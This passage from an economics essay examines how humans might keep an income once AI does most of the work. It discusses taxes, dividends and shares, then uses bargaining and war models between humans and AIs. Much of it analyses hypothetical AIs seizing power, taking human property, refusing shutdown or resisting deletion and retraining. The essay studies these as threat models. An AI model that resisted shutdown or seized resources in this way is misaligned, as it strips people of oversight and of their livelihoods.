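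They also see promise in heavy taxes on large inheritances, combined with grants to people who inherit little. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned for, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. But the government would collect nothing until the owners died. Medicine that greatly extended people's lives would delay the tax, and AIs that owned wealth might never die.

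Economists disagree about when to tax AI directly. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax becomes desirable once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. *Redistributive Policies* finds that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax at first, because ownership of AI is concentrated. Later, most income would go to the owners of scarce hardware rather than software, so a token tax would raise less and less revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes an older objection, that officials may struggle to define a robot or an automated task for tax purposes.

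### When AIs own the capital

An AI company that runs itself could reinvest nearly everything it earns. It would pay no wages, report little profit and buy almost nothing that people consume, so it would escape most existing taxes. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would then have to tax the AIs' capital directly.

They treat taxing the AIs' capital like harvesting a forest, where taking too much now means less grows back later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 percent.

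Suppose AIs own capital worth 500 that earns 20 percent, or 100 a year, and humans have no other income. The 4 percent tax pays humans 20 in the first year, and the remaining capital grows by 16 percent a year. After thirty years humans receive about 1,700 a year, compared with 181 without AI. But without AI they would have started with 100, and their income stays below the no-AI level for more than twelve years. To meet basic needs during those years, people would want a higher tax at first or another source of income. The government would also have to be able to enforce the tax on the AIs.

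### Checks or shares?

The best-known way to distribute the money is a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount with no conditions. Trials have generally found that such payments improve people's well-being and reduce work only a little, but *Redistributive Policies* reports that no country has made a universal basic income permanent. To keep up with how living standards would have grown without AI, the payment would have to rise faster than prices, and owners of capital would have good reason to lobby for slower increases.

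Imas told Patel that he worries about people depending on whichever politician controls their check. People now own their labor, and no election can take it away. He thinks universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares instead of cash, would leave people more secure. Trammell suggested that a government could buy shares for everyone with a broad tax, such as a consumption tax. *Redistributive Policies* adds that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these shares. Otherwise, poorer people would sell to richer ones, and ownership would become concentrated again.

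Shares have drawbacks too. A government has to guess which companies will succeed, and the dividends may be small for years. Paying $40,000 a year to 270 million adults at a 20 percent return would require $54 trillion of shares, about ten years of current federal revenue. If the government started with one year's revenue and reinvested the returns, the fund would take nearly thirteen years to reach that size. A future government could also tax the dividends or seize the shares, although voters might resist that more strongly than a cut in benefits.

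Korinek and Lockwood recommend several measures that could start before wages fall. A public wealth fund could invest in AI companies and share the returns, and the companies could promise to give away part of any exceptional profits. The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose that AI companies pay a tax in shares. All these measures would work like insurance, paying little if AI disappoints and much more if it transforms the economy.

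Existing laws provide much less than these proposals would, and lawmakers did not write them with AI in mind. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later upheld his decision, so even a popular dividend can depend on politics. A 2025 federal law provides $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 20 percent annual return, the account would hold about $27,000 when the child turned 18 and could then pay $5,300 a year, which would help but would be too little for most people to live on.

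### How quickly would help arrive?

Governments have usually adapted to economic upheaval after it happened. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) describes the welfare state, the modern income tax and the value-added tax as responses to major economic changes, sometimes late ones. A worker who loses her job at fifty may not benefit from a program that starts twenty years later.

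Imas thinks governments would respond faster to sudden unemployment than to a slow decline. When COVID-19 struck, governments spent heavily within weeks, and he expects that even a quick rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would become a national emergency. By contrast, telephone companies replaced their operators with machines slowly, between 1920 and 1940. Most of the operators found other work at lower pay, and nothing forced politicians to act. If AI gradually pushes people into worse jobs, many could end up worse off than they would have been without AI, yet never appear in the unemployment figures.

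Compensating only those who lose would cost less than paying everyone, but officials can't easily tell whether AI caused a particular layoff. Patel adds that fully replacing the salary of a software engineer who lost a $200,000 job would mean sending her several times what many people who are still working earn. Voters might reject this even if the economy could easily afford it. A negative income tax, which tops up anyone whose income falls below a set level, doesn't require officials to determine why someone's income fell, and it can start as soon as it becomes law. But it guarantees everyone the same minimum, so the engineer could still be much worse off than without AI.

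### Would rulers still care about people they don't need?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who expect AGI within a few years, argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies have looked after ordinary people largely because they needed them. Modern states depend on workers for taxes and economic strength, so they benefit from educating people. Once AI does the work, rulers could neglect their citizens, as the governments of some resource-rich states do. Laine adds that people would lose the power to strike, and that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

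Social Security counts against a simple version of this argument. It is the US government's largest expense, although most recipients will never work again. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that the rich would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago if they could, and cite research that campaign spending has only small effects on voters. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a government that abolished pensions would face opposition from those workers too. No country has tested whether votes alone would protect people in an economy that needed almost no human labor.

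The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues instead that advanced economies built the welfare state to stave off socialist revolution. If so, people could lose their protection once robot soldiers and police made revolts hopeless. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes how an AI oligarchy might emerge. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. These companies take over much of the energy and logistics industries, merge with the security services, and become able to cripple a country by cutting off its access to AI. Their owners then have no reason to support a basic income and may dismantle public education as well.

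Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and recommends competition policy as a defense. Competition could stop a few companies from controlling everyone's access to AI. But by his account, the elite would stop needing workers whether or not the AI industry was concentrated, and a thousand competing owners might be as likely as three to vote against a basic income. Spreading ownership of AI more widely would address the problem more directly.

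Trammell and Patel also acknowledge that a robot army would make revolutions easier to suppress, but they believe a society could deliberately keep power widespread. They compare this to exercise. When work stopped keeping people fit, the answer was to go to the gym rather than back to the fields. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that advanced technology may make many people more dangerous. They hope that people would keep enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world.

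A commenter on their essay replies that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared such attacks might also monitor its citizens more closely, or prefer to have fewer of them. The objection is serious, and citizens who could protect their income only by threatening mass murder would hardly be secure. Trammell and Patel's other suggestion, redistributing capital, seems much safer. It would give people some economic power without requiring them to work, though it would still need courts and officials willing to uphold their rights.

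Drago and Laine would instead try to keep people economically useful by developing AI that assists workers and, later, AI that serves individual users. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and better defenses against AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralize control. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep labor necessary forever, because if wages kept rising, firms would have a growing incentive to build machines that replace workers. They think technology that helps workers can at most delay their replacement, giving people time to secure shares and legal rights while they can still strike.

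### Could charity be enough?

If governments failed to act, a few generous billionaires might be able to support people who own little, provided they became rich enough. Laine calculates that after 16 doublings of American billionaires' wealth, 1 percent of it would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000. He measures wealth by its power to buy what people need, so higher land prices would reduce the gifts.

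Sixteen doublings multiply wealth about 65,000-fold, which would take 61 years at 20 percent annual growth and 116 years at 10 percent. The wait would be short in Laine's example of an economy that doubles every few months, but hardly any of the forecasts discussed so far come close to that growth rate.

Smaller gifts could come sooner. Laine's figures imply that American billionaires now own about $6 trillion. If that wealth grew by 20 percent a year for 32 years, 1 percent of it could provide $5,000 for each person in the poorer half of humanity. At a 20 percent return, the gift would raise the income of the smallholder with $4,100 in wealth from $2.25 a day to about $5. But without AI, his income would have reached about $13 a day after thirty years if it had started at $3 and grown by 5 percent a year. Charity on this scale could relieve a great deal of suffering and still leave him worse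 off than if AI had never existed.

Charitable foundations may become more important because they can grow while giving money away. American law generally requires them to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year. At a 20 percent return, a foundation that spent only this minimum would grow by roughly 15 percent a year, and its donations would grow at the same rate. The people who run the foundation would choose the recipients, and nobody would have a right to a donation.

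### Countries without an AI industry

A country whose people have lost their export jobs to foreign machines may have no AI companies within its jurisdiction to tax, and the citizens of richer countries may not want to share their profits from AI. *Redistributive Policies* points out that it makes no difference to people in such a country whether the profits go to foreigners or to AIs. Even if humans own all the AI in the world, people there could be in much the same position as humanity would be if AIs owned everything.

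How much such a country loses depends partly on who profits from AI. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. If free AI models stay only a few months behind the best ones, Nigerian firms could use them to offer better services at home. This would help Nigerians as consumers, but it wouldn't make them owners of the computers and robots that would generate most of the income.

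Trammell would therefore prioritize buying shares in the world economy early, through a public fund or subsidies for citizens' own investments, over retraining workers. If a country invested 2 percent of its present national income abroad each year for thirty years and reinvested returns of 20 percent a year, its fund would then earn 4.7 times the country's present income every year. Without AI, 5 percent annual growth would have raised the country's income to 4.3 times its present level over the same period. With returns of 10 percent, the fund would earn only a third of present income. In both cases the country would need other income during those thirty years, and foreign governments would have to let it keep the shares.

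## What share could humans bargain for against a stronger party?

Foreign owners might let a poor country keep its shares, and AIs might pay a tax, because a deal suits them better than a fight. How much they would concede depends largely on what each side would have without a deal.

### How a bargain divides the gains

Suppose a musician can earn 30 a night playing in the street, and a café can earn 50 without music. Together they would earn 120. She won't play for less than 30 and the café won't accept less than 50, so they are bargaining over the remaining 40. The 30 and the 50 are their fallbacks, which economists call outside options or disagreement points. If they split the gain equally, she gets 50 and the café gets 70. If she has rent due tomorrow and the café is in no hurry, she might get only 5 percent of the gain and end up with 32.

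The mathematician John Nash turned this idea into a general rule in 1950. In the Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. A later version gives the two sides different weights. Let *S* be the total income if humans and AIs cooperate, *d_h* and *d_a* their fallbacks, and *β* the bargaining weight of humans, between 0 and 1. The human income *x* then maximizes

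(*x* − *d_h*)^*β* × (*S* − *x* − *d_a*)^(1 − *β*)

At the maximum, *β* / (*x* − *d_h*) equals (1 − *β*) / (*S* − *x* − *d_a*), which rearranges to

*x* = *d_h* + *β* × (*S* − *d_h* − *d_a*)

Humans get their fallback, meaning what they would have without an agreement, plus a fraction *β* of whatever the agreement adds. Their fallback is higher if they control land and equipment they can use without AI, or if they would have a good chance in a conflict. The AIs' fallback is lower if they need human workers or if humans could do them a lot of damage. *β* reflects other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to make a binding commitment. If *β* is 0.05, human income rises by 0.95 when the human fallback rises by 1, but by only 0.05 when the AIs' fallback falls by 1.

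*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this model to humans and AI. The model doesn't require formal talks, and a breakdown need not mean war. Humans could also lose land, energy and materials to AIs through ordinary competition once the two sides stopped cooperating.

The formula assumes that each side acts as one party, knows all the numbers, values every extra unit of income equally and keeps its word. A side that is more afraid of failure would do worse than the formula suggests. Nobody knows what *β* would be between humans and AIs, so the values below are only illustrations.

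### Three bargains

Suppose that humans would have an income of 100 if AI had never existed.

In the first case, humans and AIs can produce 1,000 together. If humans refuse to cooperate, they get the 100 they would have had without AI, and the AIs get nothing. Agreement therefore adds 900. Even with a bargaining weight of only 0.05, humans get 5% of that gain on top of their 100, or 100 + 45 = 145.

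In the second case, the total is still 1,000, but the AIs could take everything in a conflict that would destroy 20, leaving them with 980 and humans with nothing. An agreement saves only that 20, so humans get 1. Even the best negotiator could not get humans more than 20, because beyond that the AIs would do better by fighting.

In the third case, the economy is ten times larger and conflict would cost the AIs 200.

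| Case | Total | Human fallback | AI fallback | Humans get if *β* = 0.05 | Humans get if *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can refuse AI | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 145 | 550 |
| AIs can take everything | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 1 | 10 |
| The same, in a larger economy | 10,000 | 0 | 9,800 | 10 | 100 |

All three deals are positive-sum compared with no deal. But in the second case humans lose 99 percent of what they would have had without AI, and in the third they lose 90 percent unless they can bargain as equals. Bargaining guarantees humans only what they would have without a deal, and AI may have lowered that amount.

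Growth alone does not solve this problem. In the third case, humans need only 1 percent of total income to break even, but they get 0.1 percent. When the human fallback is zero, human income equals *β* times the cost of conflict. If that cost had stayed at 20 while the economy grew to 10,000, humans would still get 1.

Humans therefore end up better off than without AI only if *β* times the cost of conflict, as a share of total income, exceeds the break-even share. After thirty years of 20 percent growth, the break-even share is 0.8 percent. If conflict would cost the AIs 2 percent of total income, humans need a *β* of about 0.38. With a *β* of 0.05, conflict would have to cost 15 percent. After thirty years of 10 percent growth, the break-even share is 10 percent, which humans could not get if conflict cost only 2 percent, whatever their *β*.

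Mohseni proves a similar result for an AI that no longer needs people. The AI will accept a deal that leaves humans better off than before AI only if the damage humans could do, as a fraction of what the AI could produce, exceeds the share they need. More capable AIs produce more, so the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of their output.

### Why would an AI prefer a settlement to war?

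Barnett expects AIs to take jobs and acquire property peacefully, partly because war destroys resources and the attacker might lose. A plan to seize power could also leak, especially if it needed many allies. Barnett adds that standard economic models of war predict peace between rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate, even though the models assume the parties care nothing for each other. The United States, for instance, seems better off trading with small countries than trying to occupy them.

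Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets out the model behind this argument. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, of the original resources from fighting. Together that is only 80 percent, so some division of the whole would leave both sides better off than war.

That division depends on the AI's chance of winning a war and on what humans would gain if they won. The table assumes a total of 1,000, a war that destroys 20 percent and a *β* of 0.05. In the middle column, victorious humans take over the AI economy. In the last column, they can only switch AI off and return to the old economy, which the war has reduced from 100 to 80.

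| AI's chance of winning | Human income if victors could take over the AI economy | Human income if victors could only switch AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 650 | 103 |
| 50% | 410 | 68 |
| 90% | 90 | 22 |
| 99% | 18 | 11 |

If humans could only switch AI off, they would end up below the no-AI baseline of 100 even with an equal chance of winning. They would have a weaker bargaining position because winning would return them to a damaged version of the old economy, while the AI would own a much larger economy if it won.

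An AI's ability to earn money by working doesn't limit what it could demand either. If it could earn 100 by working but had a one in ten chance of seizing 9,000, it would gain 900 on average from the attempt. A peaceful deal would have to offer it at least that much.

Goldstein is less confident than Barnett that the two sides would settle, partly because they may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, while humans think they have a 50 percent chance. With 800 left after a war, the AI will demand at least 720 and humans at least 400, for a total of 1,120, but only 1,000 is available. Such disagreements are common before wars, but Goldstein thinks they would be unusually likely here. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its chances in a conflict. Many people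 may also assume that AIs will always be docile and so overestimate humans' chances. The other main danger is that neither side trusts the other to keep a deal as AI grows stronger.

Goldstein applies the model to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Vastly stronger AIs would lose almost nothing in a conflict, and strategic models would be as irrelevant to them as they are to someone who steps on an anthill. Under the formula, the share humans could bargain for would then also be close to zero. The case for a negotiated settlement is therefore weakest for the very powerful AIs that could make the economy grow fastest.

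### Could humans bargain for enough to live on?

One critic of Barnett accepts that an AI would rather negotiate than fight, but argues that humans could never get more than the AI would lose by eliminating them, which is the limit of 20 in the second case. The critic doubts that this would be enough to sustain even today's living standards, because people need a lot of land and materials.

The critic estimates that humanity would need more than 5 percent of the world's land if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometer. That is roughly right, since 8.2 billion people at that density would take up about 6.3 million square kilometers, which is 6 percent of habitable land but only about 4 percent of all land. This area would include farmland as well as housing, because Bangladesh grows most of its own rice. Farming currently uses far more, about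 a third of the world's land, though much of that supports livestock. Better technology could reduce the area needed, but probably not within a few years.

The critic also says that people need nearly all the raw materials the world now produces to maintain their living standards. This is true, but mainly because nobody else is using them yet. Once machines had built many more mines and power plants, the same quantity would be a much smaller share of the total.

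The critic's argument is therefore strongest in the early years, when anything humans keep would also slow the AIs' growth. Suppose AIs reinvest everything and grow by 20 percent a year. If they give humans 5 percent of their capital once, their economy will always be 5 percent smaller than it could have been, which puts it a little over three months behind. If they give up 5 percent of their income every year, they grow by 19 percent a year, and after thirty years their economy is 22 percent smaller. Either arrangement would cost them more than a conflict that cost 2 percent. But a conflict would probably cost much more then, because AIs would still have few robots and would rely on power grids that people run.

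Later on, AIs might not support humanity even though doing so would take very little of their resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* compares asking them to leave Earth its sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would refuse. He would also refuse to trade the $77 for a cookie if he could buy one elsewhere for less. In the bargaining formula, human income depends on what people can do or withhold, not on what they need.

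An AI that cared about people even a little might provide for them if doing so took few of its resources. But Mohseni shows that a little care may not be enough if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to humans. For such an AI to keep providing for people, the weight it gives to human welfare must approach 100 percent as its capability grows.

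Barnett answers worries about small shares by arguing that humans might still be well off with perhaps as little as 0.01 percent of a very large economy. For that share to match what humans would have had without AI, the economy would have to be 10,000 times its no-AI size, which would take 57 years of 20 percent growth or 122 years of 10 percent growth. Barnett also says he would rather have a 99 percent chance of controlling 1 percent of the universe than a 10 percent chance of controlling 90 percent. That is a reasonable preference for someone who mainly wants a secure and comfortable life, but it assumes that the AIs would concede 1 percent, and the critic argues that they might not have to.

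According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This may make violence less likely, but it gives the AI no reason to pay them. Barnett's better reply is that AIs would respect human property to protect the legal system they also rely on. If so, taking human property could be expensive even if humans couldn't fight back. Suppose taking it disrupted trade among AIs and cost them 10 percent of a total income of 10,000. Humans could then bargain for up to 1,000, but with a *β* of 0.05 they would get only 50, half of what they would have had without AI.

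Barnett does not think a settlement is certain. He thinks that if transformative AI arrives this century, there is about a 5 percent chance that misaligned AGI will directly cause human extinction.

### What if AI still needs people?

Humans have much more to bargain with as long as AIs depend on them. In Mohseni's model, an AI works at full productivity only if humans receive enough to maintain the labor, institutions and infrastructure it uses. Suppose this takes 20 percent of all resources, humans need 10 percent to be as well off as before AI, and the AI could produce 40 percent as much without them. Any human share between 20 and 60 percent then leaves both sides better off than without each other. If the AI can produce more than 80 percent as much on its own, no share does this.

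Humans could start losing before that point. In an example from Mohseni, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, and human welfare falls below its earlier level while a deal that benefits both sides is still possible.

Economist Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful about AIs that are much stronger than humans and care nothing for them. In its first example, an AI wants zinc that belongs to humans and can buy or steal it. The AI will buy the zinc if humans can credibly threaten to punish theft. The threat is credible if humans would lose less by punishing the AI than by putting up with the theft.

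If humans can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, it has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If they can't leave, a patient AI will still let them keep part of their output so that they go on producing. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people can refuse to make more than they need to survive unless the AI pays in advance.

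Humans avoid the worst outcome in these cases, but they may still be much worse off than without AI. Suppose people who can't leave would produce 100 if the AI took nothing, and produce 1 less for each percentage point that it takes. The AI gets the most by taking 50 percent. Output then falls to 50, and humans keep 25 instead of 100. Except for the threat of punishment, these protections work only if the AI has a use for what humans produce. An AI that could produce everything better than humans can would lose little if they stopped working or moved away.

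### Workers, citizens and owners

The same formula applies when a worker bargains with an employer who could replace her with AI. Suppose her work is worth 100 to the employer, unemployment benefits would pay her 30, and her bargaining weight is 0.3. Without AI she earns 51. If AI can do her job for 40, the employer can make 60 without her, so an agreement adds only 10 to what the two would get separately, and she earns 33. A union that raised her weight to 0.9 would get her 39, but no bargaining weight could get her more than 40. If the AI costs only 20, the employer won't pay her more than 20 and she won't accept less than 30, so she lives on her benefits.

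Some people have suggested giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her, perhaps with property rights over the data that AI companies use for training. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that bargaining between firms and their own workers would not prevent excessive automation, because much of the harm falls on other firms. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. One firm replaces a worker and saves 6 after paying for the AI, but the worker spends 8 less, which costs each firm 0.8 in profit. The firm that automates gains 5.2, while the other nine lose 7.2 between them. Its workers can offer to accept lower pay, but they can't bargain on behalf of the other nine firms. All ten could agree to automate less, but each would gain by leaving the agreement. This problem is most serious while firms still depend on workers as customers.

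Citizens will lose the power to strike if AI does the work, as Laine points out, but existing law can still serve as a fallback. If the US Congress can't agree on pension reform, Social Security keeps paying under the old rules. So people who already have a legal right to an income are in a better position than people who must ask for one after losing their jobs, as long as the government keeps obeying the law.

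If AI remains a tool, its owners become the stronger party. In the second case, people who own no AI would share 1 instead of the 100 they would have had without it, while the owners would get 999. The average person would be much richer than without AI, but the median person and someone with no property would be poorer. If AIs kept the 999 themselves, the average human would be poorer too. People may have more power over human owners than over AIs, because the owners live in countries whose laws and elections can limit what they do.

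### Improving the human fallback before full automation

A better fallback would help humans more than better negotiators would. In the second case, raising *β* from 0.05 to 0.5 would increase human income from 1 to 10. If humans instead had an income of 50 that they would keep even if all cooperation ended, the AIs could expect 930 from a conflict instead of 980. Agreement would still add 20, so with *β* at 0.05, humans would get 51.

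Part of that income could come from farmland, power stations and equipment that people could operate without AI. These assets would also make a no-AI zone more realistic. People could also acquire shares or legal rights to public payments while employers and governments still need them, but these would help only if they remained valid after cooperation broke down. In *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, charlesd353 recalls that OpenAI once planned to cap its investors' profits and use everything above the cap to benefit humanity. OpenAI has since abandoned the cap, so a promise that a company can withdraw should not count as a fallback.

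Better security would lower the AIs' chance of winning a conflict. In the last column of the table above, reducing that chance from 90 to 50 percent raises human income from 22 to 68. Goldstein also recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, and measuring those capabilities more carefully so that the two sides are less likely to misjudge each other. Such limits would be easier to introduce early. Once an AI can bargain for itself, it would have good reason to refuse to let people switch it off, because agreeing would mean giving up some of its power.

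People could instead try to make conflict more damaging to AIs by threatening to destroy things the AIs need. Barnett's critic doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons would do enough damage if the AIs were widely dispersed. Such an attack would also kill a great many people, so the AIs might not believe the threat. Defenses that protect humans without destroying the economy would be a safer source of bargaining power.

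The legal scholar Peter Salib would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports his view that AIs treated as property might have to seize power to get what they want, whereas AIs with rights could negotiate. Such rights could make peace more attractive to AIs, but they would not by themselves improve what humans would have if bargaining failed, and AIs that lawfully accumulated wealth might become harder to resist. Mohseni writes that Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument for such rights, because those AIs may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

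## Would the stronger party respect human property?

People can live off shares, land or a legal right to a yearly payment only while someone upholds their claims. A retired woman today could not defend her savings by force, but they are safe because courts and police would act against anyone who took them. Barnett expects AIs to leave human property alone for similar reasons. If he is wrong, what humans own when AI overtakes them is a poor guide to how they will live afterward.

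### Why would AIs not steal?

Barnett says an AI might do what a person wants either because it shares her values or because she pays it. An AI that cared only about paperclips could do a job well and spend its wages on paperclips. Barnett thinks it would be very hard to give AIs exactly our values, because small errors could matter a great deal once AIs became powerful. Cooperation for pay requires much less, namely that both sides live under the same laws and can make agreements.

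He expects such AIs to respect human property partly out of habit. They would learn their norms from human culture, so robbing humans would be as unpopular among them as robbing pensioners is among humans. He also expects them to have practical reasons. AIs need a stable legal system to make long-term plans and keep the peace among themselves, and stealing from humans would weaken it. Each generation of AIs will become obsolete when better ones appear, so it has reason not to set a precedent of robbing the obsolete. A very capable AI could also get rich lawfully, without the risks of trying to seize power.

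Whether AIs would gain by taking human property depends partly on how much the theft would endanger their own. Suppose humans own property that earns 500 a year in an economy with a total income of 10,000, and AIs receive the other 9,500. Taking all human property would raise the AIs' income by about 5 percent, to 10,000, but each AI might then worry about being next. If AIs discount the future at 5 percent a year, and the theft adds a 1 percent yearly risk that any AI will lose its own property, the 10,000 is worth the same to them as a secure income of 8,333. That is less than the 9,500 they had before, so they would be better off leaving human property alone. If the added risk is only 0.1 percent, the equivalent secure income is 9,804, and they would gain from the theft.

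Human property is therefore safe if AIs see an attack on it as an attack on property in general, but much less safe if they regard humans as a special case. Existing laws treat foreigners, children and animals differently from adult citizens, and this doesn't usually make citizens fear for their own houses.

Owning little would give humans some protection, because AIs would gain less by taking their property. If humans received only 0.1 percent of total income, an added risk to AIs of about 0.005 percent a year would cancel the gain from theft.

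One critic of this view argues that young people today don't pass a law to take old people's property because they expect to grow old, care about their parents and would find it hard to organize. AIs might not care about humans and might organize easily. Barnett's point about obsolescence is meant to show that AIs would also expect to grow old. But an AI that can upgrade itself has less to fear from age than a person, and an AI that cares only about some goal may not mind being replaced by a successor with the same goal.

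Defenders reply that any group of AIs that robbed humans could be robbed in turn by a stronger group. When many parties gain from trade and investment, and none of them knows who will be strong later, they all have reason to support firm property rights. This argument is persuasive if there are many AIs with different goals and comparable power, but much less so if a few of them are sure to remain the strongest.

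If AI remains a tool, its human owners have the same reasons as today to respect other people's shares and houses, and are used to doing so. A person who owns nothing gets little from this unless the law also treats her pension or welfare payment as her property. US law doesn't fully do this. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them.

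### Hanson's case for law

Hanson made a similar argument years earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values*. He thinks what matters most is that humans and robots share a law that both find acceptable, and that his students and a group of experts at a workshop both missed this. Most of the students wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill. The experts were willing to accept very capable robots, but thought it essential to give them the right values.

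He compares choosing robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and would hardly care how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, he argues, we should mainly want them to respect our property. If they also rely on the law that protects our property to keep the peace among themselves, our retirement income should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

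Retired foreigners have some protections that humanity would lack. Their own governments can complain on their behalf, and a country that robbed them would attract no more of them. AIs would have no other humans to attract, so their reason for upholding the law would have to be that it benefited AIs themselves.

A commenter on Hanson's essay objects that the greatest danger is a single center of power, since for thousands of years rulers have used small advantages to oppress most people. A shared law would therefore need effective ways to stop anyone from taking control of it. The commenter thinks this might work if many AIs competed with one another. But in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that millions of copies of one system, all with the same goals, might act as a single decision-maker.

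In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people have learned to live in peace with strangers without agreeing on values, through trade, contracts, law and treaties. He accepts that peace leaves other things to fear, such as being outbid by the rich. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that an AI that wanted humans to get what they want would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. That seems right, especially for people who own nothing, because law can at best protect what they already have, while an AI that cared about them might also give them something. Hanson's advice is strongest if nobody knows how to make AIs care about people.

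### Would property rights for AIs protect humans?

AIs can't own anything under current law, and Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict likely. A company may delete or retrain its AI whenever it likes, so an AI with goals of its own has reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

They describe the situation with a simple game, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers are illustrative.

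| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | Each side gets 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same holds for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

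Signing a peace treaty wouldn't stop the two sides from attacking each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to punish the winner. Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. Every such concession makes humans poorer, so AIs would doubt that humans meant to keep it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the agreement. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and both can keep trading.

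The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally require more trades to keep the peace. But if an AI values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than 5,000. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if it is large and frequent enough compared with what the AI could seize.

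Trade also lasts only if each side expects the other to keep trading. An AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should attack as soon as it thinks humans are more likely than not to attack.

The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. AIs might at first buy land and other resources from humans, but Salib and Goldstein accept that human work would then have to remain valuable to AIs. That depends on what the AIs are short of. Suppose it takes 50 kilowatt-hours a day to support a human technician, and a robot can do her job with 10. An AI that is short of energy will use the robot. An AI with plenty of energy but too few chips may hire the technician, because it would rather use the robot's chips for something else. Salib and Goldstein concede that in the first case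 the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Chips may not stay scarce for long, since AIs could build more.

If trade does continue, they think humans could be like the Asian economies that grew rich by trading with the United States and Europe. South Koreans are poorer than Americans on average but far richer than their grandparents were. But South Korea had its own territory, an army and powerful allies while it grew, and foreign customers wanted the goods its workers made. Humans might own much less of what they need and have nobody to defend it.

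Research on human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence all comes from dealings between humans, and neither side could expect the other to become thousands of times more capable within a few decades.

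Partly for that reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep all their activities private. A sudden increase in AIs' power could lead them to abandon an arrangement that had suited them until then.

### Why might a growing party break its promises?

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational parties sometimes fight when both would prefer a settlement. One of his answers, which Goldstein applies to AI, is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement later.

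Suppose humans and AIs have a total income of 1,000 to share in each of two decades. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income and give the winner the rest. AIs have a 20 percent chance of winning in the first decade and a 90 percent chance in the second. If humans fight at once, they can expect 640 in each decade, or 1,280 in all, while the AIs can expect 320 in all. The two sides could instead agree that humans will get 650 and AIs 350 in each decade. Humans would then receive 1,300 in all and AIs 700, which is more than either could expect from an immediate war.

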